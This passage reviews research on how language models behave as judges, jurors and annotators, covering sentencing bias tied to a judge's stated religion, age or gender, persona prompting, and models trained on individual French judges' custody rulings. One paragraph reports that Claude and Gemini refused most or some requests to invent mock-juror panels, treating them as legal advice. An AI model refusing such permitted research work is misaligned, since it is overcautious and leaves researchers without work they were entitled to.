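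The effect of the judge's religion varied by model. Three models gave longer sentences under a Muslim judge than under an atheist judge, two gave shorter ones, and seven showed no significant change. These effects were larger than those of gender. A 60-month sentence under an atheist judge becomes about 66 months under a Muslim judge in Mistral Small 3 and about 54 in Nova Micro. Under a Buddhist judge, two models were harsher and two more lenient, and the counts were the same for a Christian judge.

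Hu and colleagues list only coefficients that pass the 10% threshold, which leaves out the smaller ones. An average of the listed figures would therefore overstate how strongly the models react to the judge's gender or religion.

### The other attributes

Results for the other attributes help show whether age is unusual. This table shows how many of the same 12 models gave significantly longer or shorter sentences than they did with the baseline judge.

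| Judge described as | Longer | Shorter | No significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Ethnic minority | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Homosexual | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Bisexual | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| From another province | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Communist Party member | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Member of another party | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Without savings | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Two other attributes shifted sentence length in one direction as consistently as age did. Every model that responded to a non-binary judge gave shorter sentences, and every model that responded to an ethnic-minority judge gave longer ones. Most models also gave shorter sentences when the judge was homosexual. The judge's party, registration and wealth lengthened sentences in some models and shortened them in others.

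The largest single effect is that of wealth in LFM 7B, where a judge with no savings has a coefficient of −0.513, which shortens a 60-month sentence to about 36 months. Six other models gave longer sentences when the judge was poor, so LFM 7B's result does not reflect a pattern the models share. LFM 7B is also unlikely to have learned it from Chinese judgments, which do not normally record a judge's savings.

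Most of the effects are much smaller, but they are similar in size to those of facts that might seem more relevant. Phi 4's coefficient was +0.065 when a high court, rather than a primary court, was hearing the case, and +0.085 when the judge had no savings. A model could have learned to connect higher courts with harsher sentences because those courts hear more serious cases, but there is no comparable reason to connect harshness with a judge's lack of savings.

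### Could the judge effects be chance?

With 13 judge-side values tested at the 10% threshold, an unbiased model should produce about 1.3 false positives. Phi 4 and Qwen2.5 72B each produced 9 significant results, Nova Micro produced 10, and Mistral Small 3 produced 11. If the tests were independent, an unbiased model would produce 9 or more about once in two million attempts. The real odds are less extreme because some tests share a baseline. For example, Mistral Small 3 gave longer sentences for all three religions than for the atheist version, which could partly reflect unusually short sentences in that version. Even so, chance is not a plausible explanation for totals this high.

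Chance could plausibly explain the results for two of the 12 models, Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek R1 32B. Each had only three significant results, and an unbiased model would have at least that many about 13% of the time. Across all 12 models, 90 of 156 tests were significant, compared with about 16 expected by chance alone.

The prosecutor serves as a rough control, because the same 13 values appear in the same kind of sentence about a different person. Slightly under 50 of the prosecutor's 156 coefficients are significant, about three times what chance would produce, so irrelevant facts about other people in the courtroom also affect the models. But facts about the judge have a significant effect almost twice as often, possibly because a model treats the statement about the judge as partly about itself.

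These counts depend on an appendix that is sometimes inconsistent. For GLM 4, Hu and colleagues list significant coefficients for 22 procedural labels but count 18 in their summary for temperature 0. The differences are too small to cast doubt on the overall result, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on any one coefficient.

Raising the temperature reduced the number of significant effects. Phi 4 showed bias on 39 of the 65 labels at temperature 0 and on 12 at temperature 1. Hu and colleagues suggest that randomness may hide the bias instead of removing it. Their reading is sensible because more random variation makes any average difference harder to detect. If the model still added the same number of months on average for an older judge, the extra variation would not help a court.

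### Errors measured in months

Hu and colleagues also publish coefficients in months from their regression for imbalanced inaccuracy. These measure how much further the model's sentence is from the real one, but the column heading, "Impact on Sentence Prediction (Months)", makes them easy to mistake for effects on the length of the sentence. Qwen2.5 72B has a coefficient of 6.7 months for a Muslim judge, which means that its average error is 6.7 months larger than with an atheist judge, not that it adds 6.7 months to the sentence.

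The two sets of figures often have the same sign. The real sentence is the same whatever the file says about the judge, and according to Hu and colleagues, the models are generally much harsher than the real courts. If a model is already too harsh, anything that lengthens its sentence increases its error. The figures in months for Mistral Small 3 are unusable because they are identical to the logarithmic coefficients in the earlier list. Someone seems to have copied the wrong results into the table.

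On average, the models' sentences differed from the real ones by about 65 months, or more than five years. DeepSeek R1 32B had the smallest average error, at 46 months, and LFM 40B had the largest, at 111. As a share of the real sentence, the average error was 219%. If the real sentence was 12 months, an error of that size would mean the model gave about 38 months, since a sentence can be at most 100% too short.

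The comparison between judges remains valid despite the model's poor accuracy, because the model can err equally in both versions. But poor accuracy limits what the comparison can show about competent sentencing, since a model that misses the real sentence by five years may respond to a judge's religion in ways that a more accurate model would not.

### Are more accurate models more biased?

Hu and colleagues find the opposite of what that argument implies. Across the 15 models at temperature 0, those with smaller errors showed bias on more labels. The correlation is −0.70, and one that strong would arise by chance 0.4% of the time. They interpret this as a trade-off, in which a model that learns the patterns of real judgments also learns the courts' inequalities.

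LFM 40B, which has by far the largest error and the fewest biased labels, accounts for much of the correlation. Without it, the correlation weakens to about −0.42, and with 14 models a correlation of that size would arise by chance about 14% of the time.

LFM 40B was also the least consistent model, changing its answer in 59% of documents. This suggests a simpler explanation for its position, since a very erratic model makes large errors and its randomness hides any bias from a significance test. The number of biased labels reflects how many effects are detectable, not how large they are, so comparing effect sizes across models would be a better test of the trade-off. Even if the trade-off is real, it concerns all 65 labels, and Hu and colleagues do not calculate it separately for the judge.

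Their second argument that the models learned their biases from courts is that, where models respond to a defendant's attributes, the direction tends to match earlier research on real judges. They give the example that models generally treat female defendants more leniently, but their own coefficients show that six of the nine models with a listed significant effect for female defendants gave women longer sentences than men. For a defendant's household registration, two models were harsher on outsiders and two were more lenient.

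The argument would not extend to judges in any case. Hu and colleagues had no court records of the judges' attributes, so they could not compare these coefficients with sentences handed down by real judges. They acknowledge that some of the models' biases may come from sources other than judicial records.

### Other countries and newer models

All the case files come from China, and Hu and colleagues caution that judicial fairness depends heavily on the legal system. Some of the labels would mean little in another country, and others, such as religion or membership of the ruling party, could carry different associations there. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* also names the restriction to Chinese law as the benchmark's main limitation.

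The models tested are a more pressing limit. Even the newest is nearly two years old, and most are small or medium-sized and answer without first reasoning in writing. Hu and colleagues found no sign that newer or larger models were less biased, but the models' release dates span only about a year, too short a period to predict how later models behave. They report that the one model trained to reason before answering, DeepSeek R1 32B, did not have significantly fewer problems. For the judge-side labels, it showed only three significant effects, tied for the fewest of any model, but it was also one of the two most erratic models, so the low number may reflect noise more than fairness.

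Hu and colleagues also did not systematically test other ways of prompting. They mention that asking the model to reason step by step, or letting it look up relevant legal documents, might reduce bias. Their prompt forbids the model to explain its answer, but a court using such a system would probably want an explanation. If the model had to justify each month of a sentence, the judge's age might no longer affect the result, or it might still do so without appearing in the stated reasons.

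The toolkit by Xue and colleagues lets developers repeat the experiment without writing code. A developer connects a model, and the toolkit runs it on the JudiFair files and calculates the three measures. It also accepts new labels. Xue and colleagues tried it on three models from the original study, GLM 4, Qwen2.5 72B and Gemini Flash 1.5, and reported exactly the same figures for inconsistency and numbers of biased labels. Models often vary in their answers even at temperature 0, so an exact match suggests that they reused the original outputs. Their test shows that the toolkit works, but it does not replicate the experiment.

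## Experiments that give the model an identity, or none

JudiFair put the judge's gender or religion in one sentence of the case file. Other experiments tell the model to answer as a person with given characteristics, and some of them compare its answers with those of real annotators and mock jurors who have those characteristics. Because these people are not judges, the experiments test whether assigning an identity works as a method but cannot show how female or older judges decide cases.

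### Assigned identities and real annotators

Occhipinti and colleagues used ratings that 971 people had given to 7,210 short texts on five-point scales. The raters had judged how polite a workplace email was, how intimate a tweet was, or how offensive a Reddit comment was. Twenty-three open-weight models then rated the same texts, once without a profile and again with profiles that gave one or two of these traits: gender, age, race and education. The profiles did not cover religion.

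A model's answer in this experiment is a set of five probabilities, one for each point on the scale. The similarity score *s* measures how far probability would have to move along the scale to turn the model's distribution into the group's:

*s* = 1 − ¼ Σ |*P*ₖ − *Q*ₖ|, for *k* = 1 to 4

*P*ₖ is the probability that the model gives to the first *k* points, and *Q*ₖ is the share of the group's ratings on those points. For the comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness, Llama 70B with a woman's profile put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", which only two of the four women had chosen. *P*₁ to *P*₄ were 0.84, 0.97, 0.99 and 1.00, and *Q*₁ to *Q*₄ for the women were 0.50, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.75. The differences add up to 1.30, so *s* is about 0.67, barely higher than the 0.64 without a profile. A man's profile raised the match with the men from 0.76 to 0.91.

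The results depended on the model's training. A base model has only learned to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow instructions, as chatbots have. Profiles improved the average match for 10 of the 11 base models. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse.

The average for the instruction-tuned models is close to zero because it combines opposite effects. Profiles moved these models' ratings closer to those of White people, men, and people with a high-school or college education, and further from those of Black people, Asian people, women and people with graduate degrees. Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as a split between majority and minority groups, although people with graduate degrees don't fit that description well. Stating an age made no clear difference to how well the models' ratings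 matched those of any of the eight age brackets. This is compatible with the strong age effect in JudiFair, since a model's answers can change without getting closer to a group's answers or further from them.

A second measure compares how much a group's ratings differ from the average rater's with how much the group's profile shifts the model's ratings. The figures below are for instruction-tuned models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

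| Task and group | Real difference | Shift caused by profile |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness, men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Offensiveness, Black raters | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Politeness, Asian raters | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The first row, the most relevant to a judge's gender, shows that women found the comments about as offensive as the average rater did, but the models rated them as more offensive when given a woman's profile. For Black raters, the models got the direction of the difference right but made it about 50% too large, and for Asian raters they got the direction wrong.

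The profiles mostly raised the models' ratings, whichever group they named. On offensiveness, the instruction-tuned models' ratings moved away from people's, and the models whose ratings rose most lost the most accuracy (a correlation of −0.93 across models and profiles). On politeness, the increase helped because the models had started too low, averaging 0.38 against 0.58 for people. Only 5 of the 11 politeness profiles moved the models' ratings in the direction the group actually differed.

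A better match with a group is therefore weak evidence that a model has captured the group's view. The same problem could arise in sentencing. If a model is too harsh and the words "female judge" shorten all its sentences, they will move closer to those of both female and male judges. To show imitation, a researcher would have to compare the model with both groups and find that the female identity improves the match with women more than the match with men.

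Larger models matched people better overall, but size was almost unrelated to how much a profile helped. The models had between 4 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so the largest commercial systems could behave differently. The ratings are also all in English and concern everyday texts. Deciding whether a comment is offensive doesn't involve applying the law, and a model might rely less on stereotypes where a statute limits the answer.

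### Role-play and prejudice

Playing a role can also change how a model treats other people. In *Fairness Testing of Large Language Models in Role-Playing*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write 550 roles based on 11 attributes, including age, gender, religion and occupation. The roles included Muslim imams, Christian pastors and lawyers. GPT-4o also wrote 60 questions for each role, 33,000 in total.

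One question was whether Asian or European architects produce more functional designs. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B both chose the third option offered, "I cannot make any choice." When the question first told them to suppose they were an architect, GPT-4o mini chose the Asian architects and Llama chose the European ones.

Li and colleagues asked ten models every question three times and counted an answer as biased only if the bias appeared each time. They found 107,580 biased answers, about a third of the total. Removing the assigned role reduced the number in all ten models, by 23.8% on average, so most of the bias did not depend on the role. The one-third figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, because they asked GPT-4o for roles likely to discriminate and questions likely to provoke discrimination.

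If a researcher compares a model told to decide as a Muslim judge with the same model given no role, any difference could come from the religion or from playing a role at all. Comparing a Muslim judge with a Christian judge removes the second explanation, because both prompts assign a role.

### Simulated jurors with profiles

In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) used language models as mock juries. They first asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 to invent panels of twenty realistic American jurors and to rate a piece of evidence as each juror. In spring 2025, Claude refused most of these requests and Gemini refused some, often treating them as requests for legal advice.

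Many of the jurors the models did invent were caricatures. One was 102 years old and worked as a marine biologist and a DJ. Another was Michael Scott, the manager from the television comedy *The Office*. Harrington and Stillwell brought the panels closer to census figures, but in informal tests the jurors' opinions still followed stereotypes. A Latina nurse was more likely to raise discrimination, and a white veteran often stressed law and order.

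The next experiment used profiles of real people instead of people the models had invented. About 1,200 American adults each read one of four versions of a robbery case in which a man called George confesses. The versions differed in how directly the confession pointed to his co-defendant, William. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely the confession made them to find William guilty. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 then rated the same evidence using profiles that listed each participant's sex, ethnicity, party, income and education.

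The first column of figures below shows the average gap between a model's rating and the matching person's. The other columns show whether the model rated the evidence too high (+) or too low (−).

| Model | Average error | All jurors | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 | +0.18 | −0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 | −2.16 | −2.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 | +0.98 | +0.65 |

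The model mattered far more than the juror's sex. Claude rated the confession more than two points too low for both female and male jurors, while Gemini rated it too high for both.

In each model, the figure for women is also 0.33 to 0.43 points higher than the figure for men. A model that ignored sex completely would produce this gap if the real women had rated the confession about 0.4 points lower than the real men. This explanation seems more likely than the models having exaggerated how seriously women take a confession, because the gap is nearly the same in three otherwise very different models, all compared with the same human ratings.

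Harrington and Stillwell compare the models' errors with a human benchmark of 2.03, the average distance between a real juror's rating and the human average. All three models had larger errors. However, a program that gave every juror the average rating would score 2.03 while showing no differences between people. A model that reproduced the full spread of human ratings but assigned them to jurors at random would do worse, with an average error of √2 × 2.03, or about 2.9 points, if the ratings follow a bell curve. GPT-4.1's lower error may therefore partly reflect answers that varied too little.

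When George named William outright, GPT-4.1 gave a rating of 9 to all 46 Black jurors, all 33 jurors whose education ended with a high-school diploma, and all 64 jurors with incomes between $50,000 and $74,999. Harrington and Stillwell conclude that the model treated identity as a rule that fixed the answer. A simpler explanation is that it gave a 9 to almost every juror who received that version, since it would be strange for separate rules about race, schooling and income all to produce the same number. The remaining jurors' ratings would show which explanation is right.

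A related problem is that Claude's explanations sometimes cited the juror's education, although its ratings did not depend on it. Six explanations used phrases such as "as someone with higher education", and each came with a rating of 2. But in the two versions that referred to William only as an unnamed accomplice, Claude's average rating was between 1.7 and 2.0 at every level of education.

Juror profiles had clearer effects in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026). Wu used GPT-5.4 to write 500 disputed American criminal cases and a set of juror profiles whose politics ran from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal). Twenty models played twelve jurors in each case and chose either an acquittal or one of the possible charges, which a legal expert had scored for severity. Conservative jurors chose the most serious charges and liberal jurors the least serious, with neutral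 jurors in between.

Wu also found something like an in-group effect. Each case had two alternative defendants, one who fitted a stereotype likely to win sympathy from conservatives or from liberals, and one who defied it. Nearly all the models were more lenient with the stereotypical defendant when the juror was from the sympathetic side, and harsher when the juror was from the other side.

Research on human juries has found similar patterns, but the profiles make them easy to produce. One juror is described as a 28-year-old white woman who works as a law firm assistant in Chicago, has attended Black Lives Matter protests and is likely to emphasize defendants' rights. A model that acquits more often with this profile is partly following an instruction. Replacing her with another juror can also change age, gender, race, job and politics at once, so the experiment cannot show the effect of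 any one trait. An experiment on judges would have the same flaw if it compared "a compassionate female judge" with "a strict male judge".

### Jurors without a profile

Other researchers give the model a role but no personal characteristics. For *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) repeated a mock-jury experiment about sexual assault with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, telling them only to act as jurors. The models read 24 versions of an eight-page trial transcript and gave 2,304 answers, each with a verdict and a probability of guilt from 0 to 100.

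The models' average probability was about 64, close to the human average of 59, but they convicted in only 21% of their answers, compared with 49% for people. The models' probabilities also varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 12, compared with 22 to 32 among people. Claude's standard deviation was below 3.

An invented example shows how similar averages can produce such different verdicts. Suppose a juror convicts when they put the probability of guilt above 75%. If half of a group answers 90% and the other half 28%, the average is 59% and half convict. If every model answers 64%, the average is higher but none convicts.

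### The war-crimes appeal

Posner and Saran compare a model with working judges by reusing an experiment in which Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had 31 US federal judges decide a war-crimes appeal whose details varied across four versions (a 2 × 2 design). In two versions, the defendant was a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation. In the other two, he was a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. For each defendant, the precedent, an earlier decision by the same appeals court, supported upholding the conviction in one version and reversing it in the other.

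Spamann and Klöhn later repeated the experiment with 91 students. Posner and Saran had GPT-4o decide each version 25 times. Their published comparisons imply the following approximate rates of upholding the conviction.

| Defendant and precedent | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, precedent for upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent for upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
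| Sympathetic, precedent for reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent for reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 98% of its decisions when the precedent supported doing so and in 76% when it did not. The defendant's character made no significant difference. The judges, by contrast, were significantly more lenient with the sympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no significant effect on them. On average, GPT-4o's rates differed from the judges' by 21 percentage points and from the students' by 11.

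Most of the gap between GPT-4o and the judges comes from the first row, where the human figure is uncertain because the 31 judges were divided among four versions, about eight per version. The rates imply that only eight judges reversed the conviction, and three of them gave reasons that supported upholding it. If those three made a mistake under time pressure, the judges' true response to sympathy may be weaker than it looks. GPT-4o's 25 decisions per version are repeated runs of one model, so they show how stable its answer is, not how much 25 separate decision-makers would disagree.

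None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Posner and Saran suggest that models learn from their training text the official account of judging, in which the law determines the result. If so, a model could also miss other influences that judges leave out of their opinions. Few judges would write that their own age or religion had affected a ruling. A model might still learn such an effect from the pattern of outcomes, but only if its training text showed which judge had decided each case.

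### Attempts to make GPT-4o decide like the judges

Posner and Saran then tried to bring GPT-4o closer to the judges by changing the prompt. When they asked it to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, it predicted 18 in three of the four versions and 17 in the other. The share of real judges who upheld it ranged from 40% to 100% across the versions, so the model missed nearly all the variation. It may have relied on the general fact that appeals courts uphold most decisions.

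Next, they told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. In its reasons, GPT-4o now mentioned the defendant's efforts at reconciliation but dismissed them, and his character still had no significant effect on its decisions. The model's rates moved slightly closer to the judges', but this was because the effect of precedent disappeared, not because of sympathy.

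Posner and Saran also used *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's article in which five fictional judges with different philosophies disagree about a killing. GPT-4o predicted that, when precedent supported the sympathetic defendant's conviction, two of these judges would uphold it, two would reverse it and one would abstain. Posner and Saran then told the model to apply each of the five philosophies itself, and it upheld the conviction every time. When applying legal realism, it gave policy reasons for the result that precedent already supported.

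GPT-4o could describe how different kinds of judge would disagree, but its own decision did not change when it was told to adopt their philosophies. This result is a reason for caution about experiments that assign the model an identity. However, the Fuller test covers only one version of one case, and telling a model to adopt a philosophy is different from assigning it an age or a gender.

The defendant's character had a significant effect under only one of the new prompts, which asked GPT-4o to evaluate the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. Posner and Saran say this brought the model closer to the judges. But they describe the model as more likely to approve the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, whereas the judges were less likely to uphold it. Unless that description contains a mistake, sympathy moved the model in the opposite direction from the judges.

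### Newer models on the same appeal

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment on other models and temperature settings, including two more runs of GPT-4o. In 12 of the 14 repetitions, the model was closer to the students than to the judges, though it could still differ greatly from the students. At temperature 0.7, Gemini 3 Pro's rates differed from the students' by an average of 33 percentage points and from the judges' by 60. GPT-4o had been closer to both groups.

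The two exceptions both came from GPT-4.1. At temperature 1, it differed from the judges by only 7 points and, like them, was more lenient with the sympathetic defendant. At 0.7, the difference grew to 25 points and the effect of sympathy disappeared. It also tended to decide against the precedent. Because the model's resemblance to human judges depended on the temperature setting, it is poor evidence that the model has learned how they decide.

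Some of the newer models could read the whole trial judgment and precedent, while GPT-4o had worked from summaries. Three of the eight repetitions with full documents showed a sympathy effect in the same direction as the judges', and one showed the reverse. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries may have removed subtle details about the defendant. A model that seems unaffected by an extra-legal factor may therefore only have been given text that omitted or obscured it.

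### Forty models and sixteen justices

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested 40 models on 1,749 US Supreme Court cases decided between 2006 and 2026, which span many more areas of law than a single appeal. They told the models to pretend to be a Supreme Court judge, described each case, and asked them to choose one side or neither. They then compared the answers with the votes of the 16 justices who served during those years. Individual votes were available for 1,444 of the cases.

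The researchers placed justices and models on a single line from liberal to conservative. In its usual form, the method estimates the chance that justice or model *i* votes for side A in case *c* as

*P* = Φ(β*c*θ*ᵢ* − α*c*)

θ*ᵢ* is the position on the line, β*c* is how sharply the case separates left from right, and α*c* is how far the case favors side B whatever the voter's politics. Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The method works from voting patterns alone, so nobody has to label a ruling as liberal or conservative. Aldahoul and colleagues only fixed which end was which, with Antonin Scalia as the conservative anchor and Ruth Bader Ginsburg as the liberal one.

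The analysis left out eight models that had answered "neither" in more than half of the cases. All the others were to the left of Chief Justice John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, two moderate conservatives. Some were near the middle of the line, and a few were further left than Ketanji Brown Jackson. The line also places the conservatives Brett Kavanaugh, Amy Coney Barrett and Neil Gorsuch closer to the center than Roberts, which weakens the result.

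The models also agreed about equally often with justices appointed by Democrats and by Republicans, since many Supreme Court decisions are unanimous or nearly so. A model's position therefore depends mostly on the smaller number of cases that divided the Court. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, was furthest to the left in several comparisons, but its answers often changed when the researchers reordered the options, so its extreme position may partly reflect erratic answers.

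The models' training data may also have included accounts of these cases, so a model could choose the winning side by recalling the outcome, without analyzing the law. Posner and Saran chose a modified case partly to avoid this problem, but they tested only one case.

With only sixteen justices, the comparison also cannot separate gender from politics. Four of the five justices appointed by Democrats are women, compared with two of the eleven appointed by Republicans. A model that votes with the liberal justices will therefore usually also vote with most of the women.

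### No stated identity does not mean neutrality

In all these experiments, a model with no assigned identity still answered more like some people than others. Occhipinti and colleagues measured this directly by comparing the answers each model gave without a profile to each group's ratings. All the models were closest to college-educated raters. Every base model and most instruction-tuned models were also closer to White raters than to Black or Asian raters. Base models' similarity to White raters exceeded their similarity to Black raters by 0.089, which is equivalent to moving more than a third of the probability one point along the scale.

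By contrast, the models matched men's and women's ratings about equally well, with average gaps below 0.01. If that held for judges, a prompt without a gender would be a fair midpoint between male and female. It might not hold, because the men and women in this sample gave similar ratings, and a model can easily be equally close to two groups that hardly differ.

Sun and colleagues suggest that their simulated jurors may also have had a default racial perspective. The models, like the people in the original experiment, were harsher towards White defendants than Black ones. When asked how personally ashamed they felt of the defendant's behavior, the models gave slightly higher ratings for White defendants, which Sun and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models judged them as members of their own group. The evidence is weak, because the correlation between the defendant's race and the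 reported shame was only 0.085, and a model can give a shame rating without belonging to any group.

A model's defaults can also change during training. In the experiment by Occhipinti and colleagues, the base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, while most of the instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest. Aldahoul and colleagues found a similar change in politics when they gave American survey questions to three families of models. The base versions were mostly near the political center, and the instruction-tuned versions were close to strong Democrats. A court that updates its software could therefore change whose views the system most resembles, even if the prompt stays the same.

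Aldahoul and colleagues also asked models to answer as members of Congress and as ordinary voters, and some models' political leanings differed by role. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models as a legislator, among those nearest the center as a justice, and among the most liberal as a voter. Phi 3.5 MoE was one of the most liberal as a legislator and one of the most conservative as a voter. The questions also differed between roles, so the role alone may not explain these changes. Still, a model's default in one setting does not reliably predict its default in another, so a court would have to measure the default on the kind of case the system will handle.

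## Models trained on a single judge's rulings

A model trained on a judge's past rulings learns from what that judge decided, rather than from a prompt saying that the judge is a woman or a Muslim. To test whether it matters who the judge is, Zambrano trained a separate model on the rulings of each of 13 French judges and compared these models with a general one trained on the rulings of many others.

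### Building the models

Appeal courts rule separately on where each child will live, so 10,306 custody cases produced 18,937 rulings. The child went to live with the mother in 67.3% of rulings, with the father in 22.3% and with each in turn in 10.5%.

A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted the judge's name, the outcome and the facts from each decision. The facts covered what each parent asked for, the child's own preference, any abuse, neglect or addiction, and practical matters such as jobs, housing and distance from school. French law restricts the profiling of judges, so Zambrano replaced the names with code names such as "Orillon". He checked the extracted outcomes against 500 rulings annotated by hand but did not check the extracted facts.

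Zambrano then trained three conventional classifiers to predict the outcome from the facts. Two of them, random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees, and the third, support vector classification (SVC), fits boundaries between the outcomes. The judge-specific models covered 13 judges, each with more than 300 rulings. He trained the general model only on judges with fewer rulings than that, so its training data included none of the 13 judges' rulings, but it was about 15 to 39 times as large as the judge-specific models' data. He held back a fifth of each set of rulings for testing and ran the experiment twice with slightly different settings.

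### The headline figures

Zambrano reports an F1 score of up to 92.85% for the judge-specific models and 82.63% for the general model. F1 combines two measures. Precision (*P*) is the share of the model's predictions of an outcome that are correct, and recall (*R*) is the share of the real instances of that outcome that the model finds:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The best score came from the SVC model of Orillon, a judge in Lyon, on 63 test rulings.

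| Actual outcome | Predicted mother | Predicted father | Predicted shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 38 | 0 | 3 |
| Father | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Shared | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The model predicted shared residence ten times and was right seven times, so precision was 0.7. It found all seven real instances, so recall was 1 and F1 was 0.82. F1 was 0.96 for mother and 1 for father. Zambrano averages the three F1 scores so that the rarer outcomes count as much as the common one. The average is 92.85%. A program that always answered "mother" would be right about 67% of the time, but its average F1 would be 27%.

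Orillon's score is the highest of 78, one for each combination of 13 judges, three classifiers and two runs. The classifier that produced it made three mistakes in 63 rulings. In the second run, the same classifier made six mistakes on Orillon's rulings, and F1 fell to 86.54%. The general model's 82.63% came from a different classifier and from 2,376 rulings by other judges, so the two headline figures are not directly comparable.

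Zambrano also tested the models on the same rulings, which is a much better comparison. The averages below are calculated from his results for the 13 judges in the second run.

| Classifier | Judge's own model | General model | Judges whose own model did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.6% | 79.2% | 13 of 13 |
| XGBoost | 81.9% | 78.8% | 9 of 13 |
| SVC | 83.3% | 77.5% | 9 of 13 |

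In these data, models trained on a single judge's rulings have an advantage over the general model of three to six points rather than ten. With SVC, however, the general model scored higher on Orillon's rulings than the model trained on Orillon's rulings alone, 88.59% to 86.54%.

### Testing the models on other judges

Zambrano then ran each judge's model on the other judges' rulings. With random forest, the average score fell from 84.6% to 78.5%. He concludes that the models capture stable individual patterns that are "not transferable to other judges".

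That conclusion is too strong, because a model that scores 78.5% on other judges' rulings has learned a good deal that transfers. For seven of the 13 judges, at least one other judge's random forest model also scored higher on their rulings than their own model did. A Besançon judge's model scored 92.1% on the rulings of a judge in Réunion, whose own model scored 84.7%. Each judge's model was compared with 12 others on a small test set, so luck probably explains some of these results.

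Much of what the models learn from a judge's rulings seems to reflect the parents' own positions. French civil judges are not allowed to go beyond what the parties request, and the requests and the child's preference were by far the most useful facts in every model. Without them, the score of the random forest model of the Besançon judge fell from 0.81 to 0.51. Removing the facts about abuse, neglect and fitness as a parent hardly changed most scores. The importance of practical matters ranged from about 9% of the total in one judge's model to 31% in another's, but models trained on a few hundred rulings would differ somewhat even if the judges did not.

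### Does the judge change the outcome?

*Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (2024) defends the logic of such studies, arguing that if something that should be irrelevant predicts a judgment, the judge may have been using discretion. But a judge's identity can predict an outcome without influencing it. Zambrano cites a study by Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling that predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 65% accuracy from the judges' surnames alone. The judge elected for the country being sued normally sits on the case, so the surnames also indicate which country is being sued.

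Differences between courts may also affect the models trained on the French judges' rulings. Eleven of the 13 judges sat in only one city, and outcomes differ between cities. Fathers received residence in 15% of rulings in Pau and 30% in Agen. A judge's model may therefore reflect local families, lawyers or customs. Zambrano's comparison does not separate the effects of the judge, the lawyer and the court, which *Predicting Court Decisions for Alimony* (2020), another study of French family cases, treats as separate questions.

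His results allow a rough check, because five of the judges sat in Caen, Lyon or both. On these five judges' rulings, their own random forest models averaged 86.2%, compared with 82.3% for models of other judges from the same court and 79.3% for models of judges from other courts. About three points of the seven-point advantage therefore seem to come from the court. The remaining four could reflect the judge, though five judges are too few for a precise estimate.

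The dates of the rulings are another possible explanation. Orillon's rulings run from 2008 to 2012, while the general model's run from 2001 to 2022. If courts changed their approach to shared residence, a model trained on a few years would have an advantage on rulings from those years. Zambrano drew his test rulings from the same period as the training rulings. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) used a stricter test. He trained a model of the US Supreme Court justices on fifteen years of material and tested it on a later term, where it predicted 74% of individual votes correctly.

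The test rulings may also include near-copies of the training rulings, because siblings share their parents, most of the facts and probably the outcome. Zambrano does not say that he kept siblings in the same set, and each judge's test set is exactly a fifth of that judge's rulings, rounded up, as it would be if he had drawn the children one by one. A model could then be trained on one child's ruling and tested on her brother's. This would help only the judge's own model, since the others were not trained on that family's rulings.

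The general model's results suggest that something of this kind happened. Again with random forest, it scored 82.3% on test rulings from its own pool and 79.2% on those of the 13 judges. The judge-specific models averaged 78.5% both on the pool's rulings and on each other's, so the pool was not easier. The general model therefore also did about three points better on rulings from its own pool. One judge's habits cannot explain that gap, but shared families, courts or years could.

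Zambrano deals better with the differing shares of outcomes. Mothers received residence in 58% of one judge's rulings and 75% of another's, so a model could score higher just by learning how often its judge chose the mother. He prevented most of this by rebalancing the training data until the three outcomes were about equally common. The shares still affect F1 when the test rulings differ, which is another reason to distrust the main comparison.

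He also recognises that a judgment's wording can reveal its result. France's highest civil court uses one stock phrase to introduce an argument when it rejects an appeal and another when it allows one, so a model can score very well without predicting anything. Reducing each case to simple facts removes such phrases, but the facts still come from the judge's account. If a judge mentions a father's poor housing only when ruling against him, housing will look decisive. Other facts on the list, such as whether a parent is fit or "invested" in the child, are close to conclusions.

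Zambrano also does not report whether the courts assigned cases at random, so his judges may have heard different kinds of cases. He discusses a study of asylum decisions in which judges who rarely granted asylum received a disproportionate number of vulnerable claimants.

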